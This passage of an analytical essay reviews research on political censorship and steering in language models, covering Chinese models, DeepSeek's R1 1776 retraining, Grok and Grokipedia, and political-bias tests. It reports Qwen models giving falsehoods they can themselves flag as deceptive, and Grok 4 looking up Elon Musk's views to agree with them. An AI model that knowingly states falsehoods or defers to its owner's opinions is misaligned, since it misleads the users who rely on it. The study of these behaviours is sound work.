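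The increase in optimism is the most reliable of these findings because Fafuła hypothesized it before collecting the data, whereas the measure of uncertain language came later. Both modified versions came from the same developer, and the study covers only one task, so other modifications may have different effects. Fafuła discarded an earlier set of results after finding that a formatting fault had garbled the modified Gemma's instructions. Anyone who compares a downloaded "uncensored" model with its original could encounter the same fault and attribute its effects to the missing refusals.

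Ordinary post-training can also make a model more optimistic. Sabat (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, found that a post-trained model was consistently more positive about investments than its base model. If refusals suppressed a base model's natural optimism, one would expect the base model to be more positive. The studies differ in their tasks, but they give little support to the idea that removing refusals returns a model to its original, uninfluenced state.

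### How to measure withheld knowledge

A researcher could estimate how much knowledge refusals hide by looking only at questions that the ordinary version of a model declines and the modified version answers. Suppose there are 40 such questions, each with four options. If the modified version knows *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

expected right answers = *k* + (40 − *k*)/4

A model that knew nothing would get about 10 right by guessing. If the modified version gets 30 right, *k* is about 27, so the original model probably knew the answers to about two-thirds of the questions but refused to give them. If the modified version gets only 10 or 11 right, almost all the answers it added are guesses.

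Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to this comparison because models decline so few of their questions. The comparison would need harmless questions that models tend to refuse, like those in Kim and Kim's experiment, but with checkable answers. For questions about politics, the researcher would again have to decide who writes the answer key. She could avoid some of that difficulty by asking for figures that anyone can recalculate from original records, such as election turnout. She could also use those records to detect whether a model that had stopped refusing was inventing statistics.

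## Censored and editorially steered models in use

Researchers who alter a model themselves know what they changed, but people who use a commercial chatbot usually don't know what its developer, or a government, has decided it may say. They also rarely have an unrestricted copy to compare it with.

Some of the restrictions on Chinese models are public. Since August 2023, China has required companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public. The rules require them to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The regulator also audits how chatbots answer politically sensitive questions.

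### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

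| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| OpenAI's GPT models | Under 3% | 6% to 10% |

The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

BaiChuan refused most often, yet it seems about as accurate as the GPT models, partly because a model can't give a false answer to a question it refuses. If the last column includes refusals in the total, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely wrong, compared with about 34% of DeepSeek's.

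"Completely inaccurate" covers omissions as well as falsehoods. For example, an answer about Gao Yu gets this grade if it doesn't say she is a journalist who was arrested. Some replies disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One reply described internet censorship as the government managing the internet in accordance with the law. Others invented facts, such as that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can come from ignorance as well as censorship. Their grading agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

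### Missing text, training or a filter on the website

A Chinese model could do badly on these questions even if no one trained it to. Decades of censorship have removed information from the Chinese web, so the model may never have read the relevant facts.

Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models, so gaps in Chinese-language text probably aren't the whole explanation. The test is imperfect because a model trained on little text about an event in any language would do badly in both Chinese and English.

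Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive topics, which they could find on Baidu, a censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics, which counts against the idea that Chinese developers are just less skilled or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused far less often than the others, though its academic origins may be the reason. Pan and Xu caution that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

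Comparing two copies of one model shows more clearly what the company running it adds. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked eight systems 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The systems included DeepSeek-R1 on the developer's own service and the same model hosted by Amazon. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between each system's answers and those of the other systems. The answers from DeepSeek's own service were unusually far from the rest, but those from Amazon's copy were not. On sensitive American subjects, the two copies were almost indistinguishable.

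The same method found that Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers to questions about Meta, while the open version of the underlying Llama 4 model did not. Companies outside China also seem to shape what their products say about subjects that concern them.

The method needs no answer key, but it measures how unusual an answer is rather than how accurate it is. Suppose seven systems give the same false account and the eighth gives the true one. If the distance is 0.1 between two false accounts and 0.5 between a false account and the true one, the truthful system scores 0.5 and the others about 0.16 each, so the truthful system would look like the censored one. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their comparison models were Western and that other models might have given different results.

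Some of DeepSeek's restrictions are also in the model itself. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that the downloadable version of R1 censored but three American models did not classify as unsafe. This doesn't contradict the finding about Amazon's copy, because Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that triggered censorship, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum used a general set. Websites can add restrictions. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but its official website was much stricter.

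Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were outright refusals, and the other 97.3% were standard statements favourable to the Chinese government, such as a declaration that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. A test that counts apologies and phrases like "I cannot" would miss nearly all of this censorship, so refusal rates can greatly understate it.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss censorship

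A model can censor its answers on Chinese politics and still do well on general tests. The US government agency NIST tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. But when asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. If one exam question in 1,000 concerned such subjects, a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points.

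Kimi's English answers agreed with only 7% of the talking points, so an auditor who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the problem.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

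These tests rely on a rival government's list of Chinese claims that it considers misleading. The announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the US Secretary of Commerce saying that American AI dominates. Many of the judgements may be correct, but a sceptic has good reason to want someone else to check the list. The difference between Kimi's answers in Chinese and English is more convincing, because an unfair list would not easily explain why the same model agreed with it nearly four times as often in one language as in the other.

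Newer models vary widely in how they handle claims critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving these claims and with requests involving harmless political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving the harmless claims and 18% of those involving the critical ones, while the difference was under ten percentage points for ten of the models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving the critical claims. *InfoOps Bench* argues that a model that rejects such claims is filtering by political sensitivity rather than falsehood, since the claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. This inference about the model is reasonable, but it relies on the authority of those sources to establish that the claims are true.

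Models developed outside China also refuse political requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused political content that showed very little malicious intent.

### What a censored model knows

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether Chinese models know the facts they leave out, focusing on two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 100, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to prepare their methods and 90 for the test. Because falsehoods scored lower than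 refusals, this selection favoured questions that the model answered falsely.

They then compared new answers with a list of more than 1,500 reference facts:

| Model | Reference facts mentioned | Replies contradicting at least one | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 37% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14% | 45% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15% | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 4% | 0% |

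Fewer than half of the Chinese models' replies contradicted a reference fact, even on questions chosen to produce falsehoods. The rate is probably lower for questions about Chinese politics in general.

The Qwen models sometimes gave the correct answer when asked again. Casademunt and colleagues also changed how they asked the questions, and in some experiments trained the models on examples of honest answers about other subjects. Taken together, the smaller Qwen model's ten replies to each question conveyed 26% of the reference facts before honesty training and 73% after it. The training did not cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the information.

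Qwen3-32B could also recognise many of its own falsehoods. When the researchers presented its answers as another model's work, it classified 81% of the untruthful answers and 8% of the truthful ones as deceptive. This is strong evidence that the falsehoods are at least partly a failure of honesty, as the MASK benchmark defines it, and not just of knowledge.

### Reference facts from another model

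GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference facts. It answered each question 20 times, and another model broke the answers into separate claims. The researchers kept claims that appeared in at least three answers and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged likely to be correct. Gemini then graded the Chinese models' replies against these claims. No step compared a claim with an original document.

A mistake shared by the American models could have passed every check, and a Qwen reply that corrected it would have counted as containing a falsehood. GPT-4.1-mini's own score of 82% mostly measures how consistent it is with itself.

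Some of the reference facts are easy to check, such as the statement that Liu Xiaobo helped to draft Charter 08, a call for democratic reform. Others are interpretations, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". The researchers also told the model that extracted the claims to keep only those likely to be censored in China. This makes sense for studying censorship, but it leaves little room for cases where the Chinese government's account is right and its critics are wrong.

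The circularity is less of a problem for the conclusion that the models are hiding information. Contradictions between Qwen's replies show, without any reference facts, that at least one reply is wrong, but not which one. Qwen's ability to classify its own answers doesn't settle the matter, because it might be detecting the style of an official statement, much as some probes detected political leaning instead of truth. A more independent test would use questions about facts that can be checked against surviving primary evidence, such as the date of a court verdict or the text of a law.

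### Removing DeepSeek's censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship. *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the retrained model, claims that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". But the test it describes for sensitive subjects, with over 1,000 examples, measured how often the model evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer, so a model could pass by giving frank but false answers.

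Naseh and colleagues tested accuracy separately. R1 1776 refused none of their 10,030 questions, and they got the original R1 to answer 97.9% of them without retraining it. For 600 of the questions, they had two OpenAI models judge whether R1 or R1 1776 gave the more accurate answer. One preferred the original R1 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. If R1 and R1 1776 had been equally accurate, chance would rarely have produced a result above 54%.

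In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. The judge rejected both claims and preferred R1's account of him as an activist since the late 1970s who had signed the charter but not written it. As with the crime figures in Mahmoud and colleagues' example, a reader could easily mistake R1 1776's errors for suppressed facts.

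This comparison suggests that Perplexity's retraining made the model less accurate on these subjects, but it has weaknesses. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. Naseh and colleagues were also comparing R1 1776 with their own method, so they had some interest in the outcome. And most users would never have seen the R1 answers that the judges preferred, because R1 usually produced an official statement when asked the same questions in the ordinary way. R1 1776 may therefore still be more informative for its users.

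The retraining may also have left some censorship in place. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. It answered freely at full precision, but when they stored its parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory, refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions returned. Someone who downloads a compressed copy may therefore get a more censored model than the one Perplexity tested.

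### Grok's claim to seek the truth

Elon Musk's company xAI presents its chatbot Grok as an alternative to models that defer to established media. xAI advertised Grok-3 in February 2025 as "maximally truth-seeking", according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). Grok can draw on posts from X, the social network which Musk owns and has called the best source of news.

Grok relies on different sources when it uses X, but it still relies on sources. CJR describes news summaries that Grok wrote from popular posts, including a false story, apparently based on a joke, that the basketball player Klay Thompson had vandalised houses with bricks. Grok also used conventional sources more than its publicity might suggest. When a researcher at the Reuters Institute asked Grok-2 about the German elections, it mostly cited official websites and mainstream news organisations.

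The best evidence for xAI's claim is Grok 4.20's 78% non-hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which The Decoder reported as a record. But in NewsBench, 43% of Grok's responses contained at least one factual error, the highest rate of the four chatbots, though both results can be correct.

The non-hallucination rate covers only questions that a model does not answer correctly. If Grok got 30 of 100 questions right, a rate of 78% would mean that it abstained on about 55 of the remaining 70 and answered about 15 wrongly. If it got none right, it could still have a rate of 78% by abstaining on 78 and answering 22 wrongly. The record therefore shows that Grok 4.20 is unusually likely to abstain rather than answer wrongly, which is valuable, but it does not show that Grok answers more questions correctly than other models. The Decoder also reports that Grok was well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview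 and GPT-5.4 on a broader index of ability.

A chatbot has more chances to fail on NewsBench, because a single error makes a long reply count as inaccurate. To discuss current events, it must also choose among web pages and report them correctly. Willingness to say "I don't know" helps little if it has found a page and misread it. The two tests may also have used different versions of Grok.

Grok has not always been good at abstaining. CJR gave Grok-3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked for each article's publisher, date and web address. Grok-3 identified the right article 21% of the time and got every detail right only five times. It never declined to answer, so its non-hallucination rate on that task was zero.

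Grok's record is not good evidence that it finds truths that respected institutions miss, because AA-Omniscience takes its answers from publications judged authoritative.

### Musk's opinions and Grokipedia

Grok has also given special treatment to its owner, Elon Musk. Arbabi and Kerschbaum cite a TechCrunch report that Grok 3 briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions, including one about the conflict in the Middle East. xAI said that when asked for its opinion, the model had looked up what Musk or the company thought so that it could agree with them. The company then changed Grok's instructions.

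Many of the questions had no correct answer, so these searches provide little evidence about Grok's accuracy. But they show that a model can defer to a person without being explicitly told to. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches. If the same preference had come from training and left no visible trace, an outsider would have needed something like Arbabi and Kerschbaum's comparison to find it.

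In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok and intended to correct what Musk sees as Wikipedia's political bias. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared the two encyclopedias in *What did Elon change?* and found that much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's, though articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of links to sites such as the conspiracy-theory site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

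Using Wikipedia's own source ratings to judge Grokipedia is circular, although the study also used ratings from outside scholars, and few people would defend Stormfront as a source on most subjects. A larger limitation, shared with NewsBench, is that rating sources is a poor substitute for checking the statements themselves. Passages that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia presumably also contain Wikipedia's mistakes.

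To compare the accuracy of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, a researcher could collect statements on which they contradict each other and that can be checked against original records, such as votes, court rulings and company accounts. People who didn't know which encyclopedia each statement came from could then check the records. This would also give Grokipedia credit for any errors in Wikipedia that it had corrected.

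### Developers' tests of even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic have answered accusations of political bias with tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model checks the replies for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias.

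The second figure is less reassuring than it seems because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all replies would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democratic position on an issue and one for an essay defending the Republican position. Claude then judges whether the two replies are equally helpful and thorough. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Gemini and Grok scored higher than the Claude models even though Claude was the judge, which is some reassurance that the grading was fair.

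These tests mostly avoid the problem of who writes the answer key, because a judge can compare two essays without knowing which party is right. For the same reason, they are poor measures of accuracy. A model could pass after inventing a statistic for each side, while one that correctly reported strong evidence for one side and weak evidence for the other might fail if the judge mistook the difference for bias. Just Facts scores falsehoods from the left and right separately, which is closer to what critics of biased chatbots want to know but requires an answer key.

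### Truth-seeking as a condition of federal contracts

The US government has made truthfulness a condition for selling language models to its agencies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

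In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Companies show compliance mainly through documents. An agency must ask for at least an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its limitations, material to help users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It can ask for more, including the results of bias tests, but the guidance discourages demands for sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters. If a company breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

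This approach has the advantage that no official has to keep a list of approved truths. The Chinese rules give the state much more control, because they apply to services offered to the public and the regulator examines the answers themselves. The American order covers only what the government buys, but a company that doesn't want to maintain a separate model for federal customers might change its product for everyone.

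However, documents are weak evidence of accuracy. A company could describe its model fully, publish a good score for even-handedness and still sell a model that is often wrong. The complaints procedure may catch some errors, but users are most likely to report answers that contradict what they already believe, and an agency would then have to decide who was right.

Testing the models directly would require an answer key. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help evaluate AI systems when agencies buy them. If those evaluations tested truth-seeking on disputed political subjects, federal officials would have to choose the questions and the correct answers, or choose someone else to do it. *Truthful AI* describes the risk of a government appointing sympathetic judges, and that risk would then apply to the test.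 Questions about later events, calculations and original records would reduce the risk, but they would leave out many of the disputes that led to the order.
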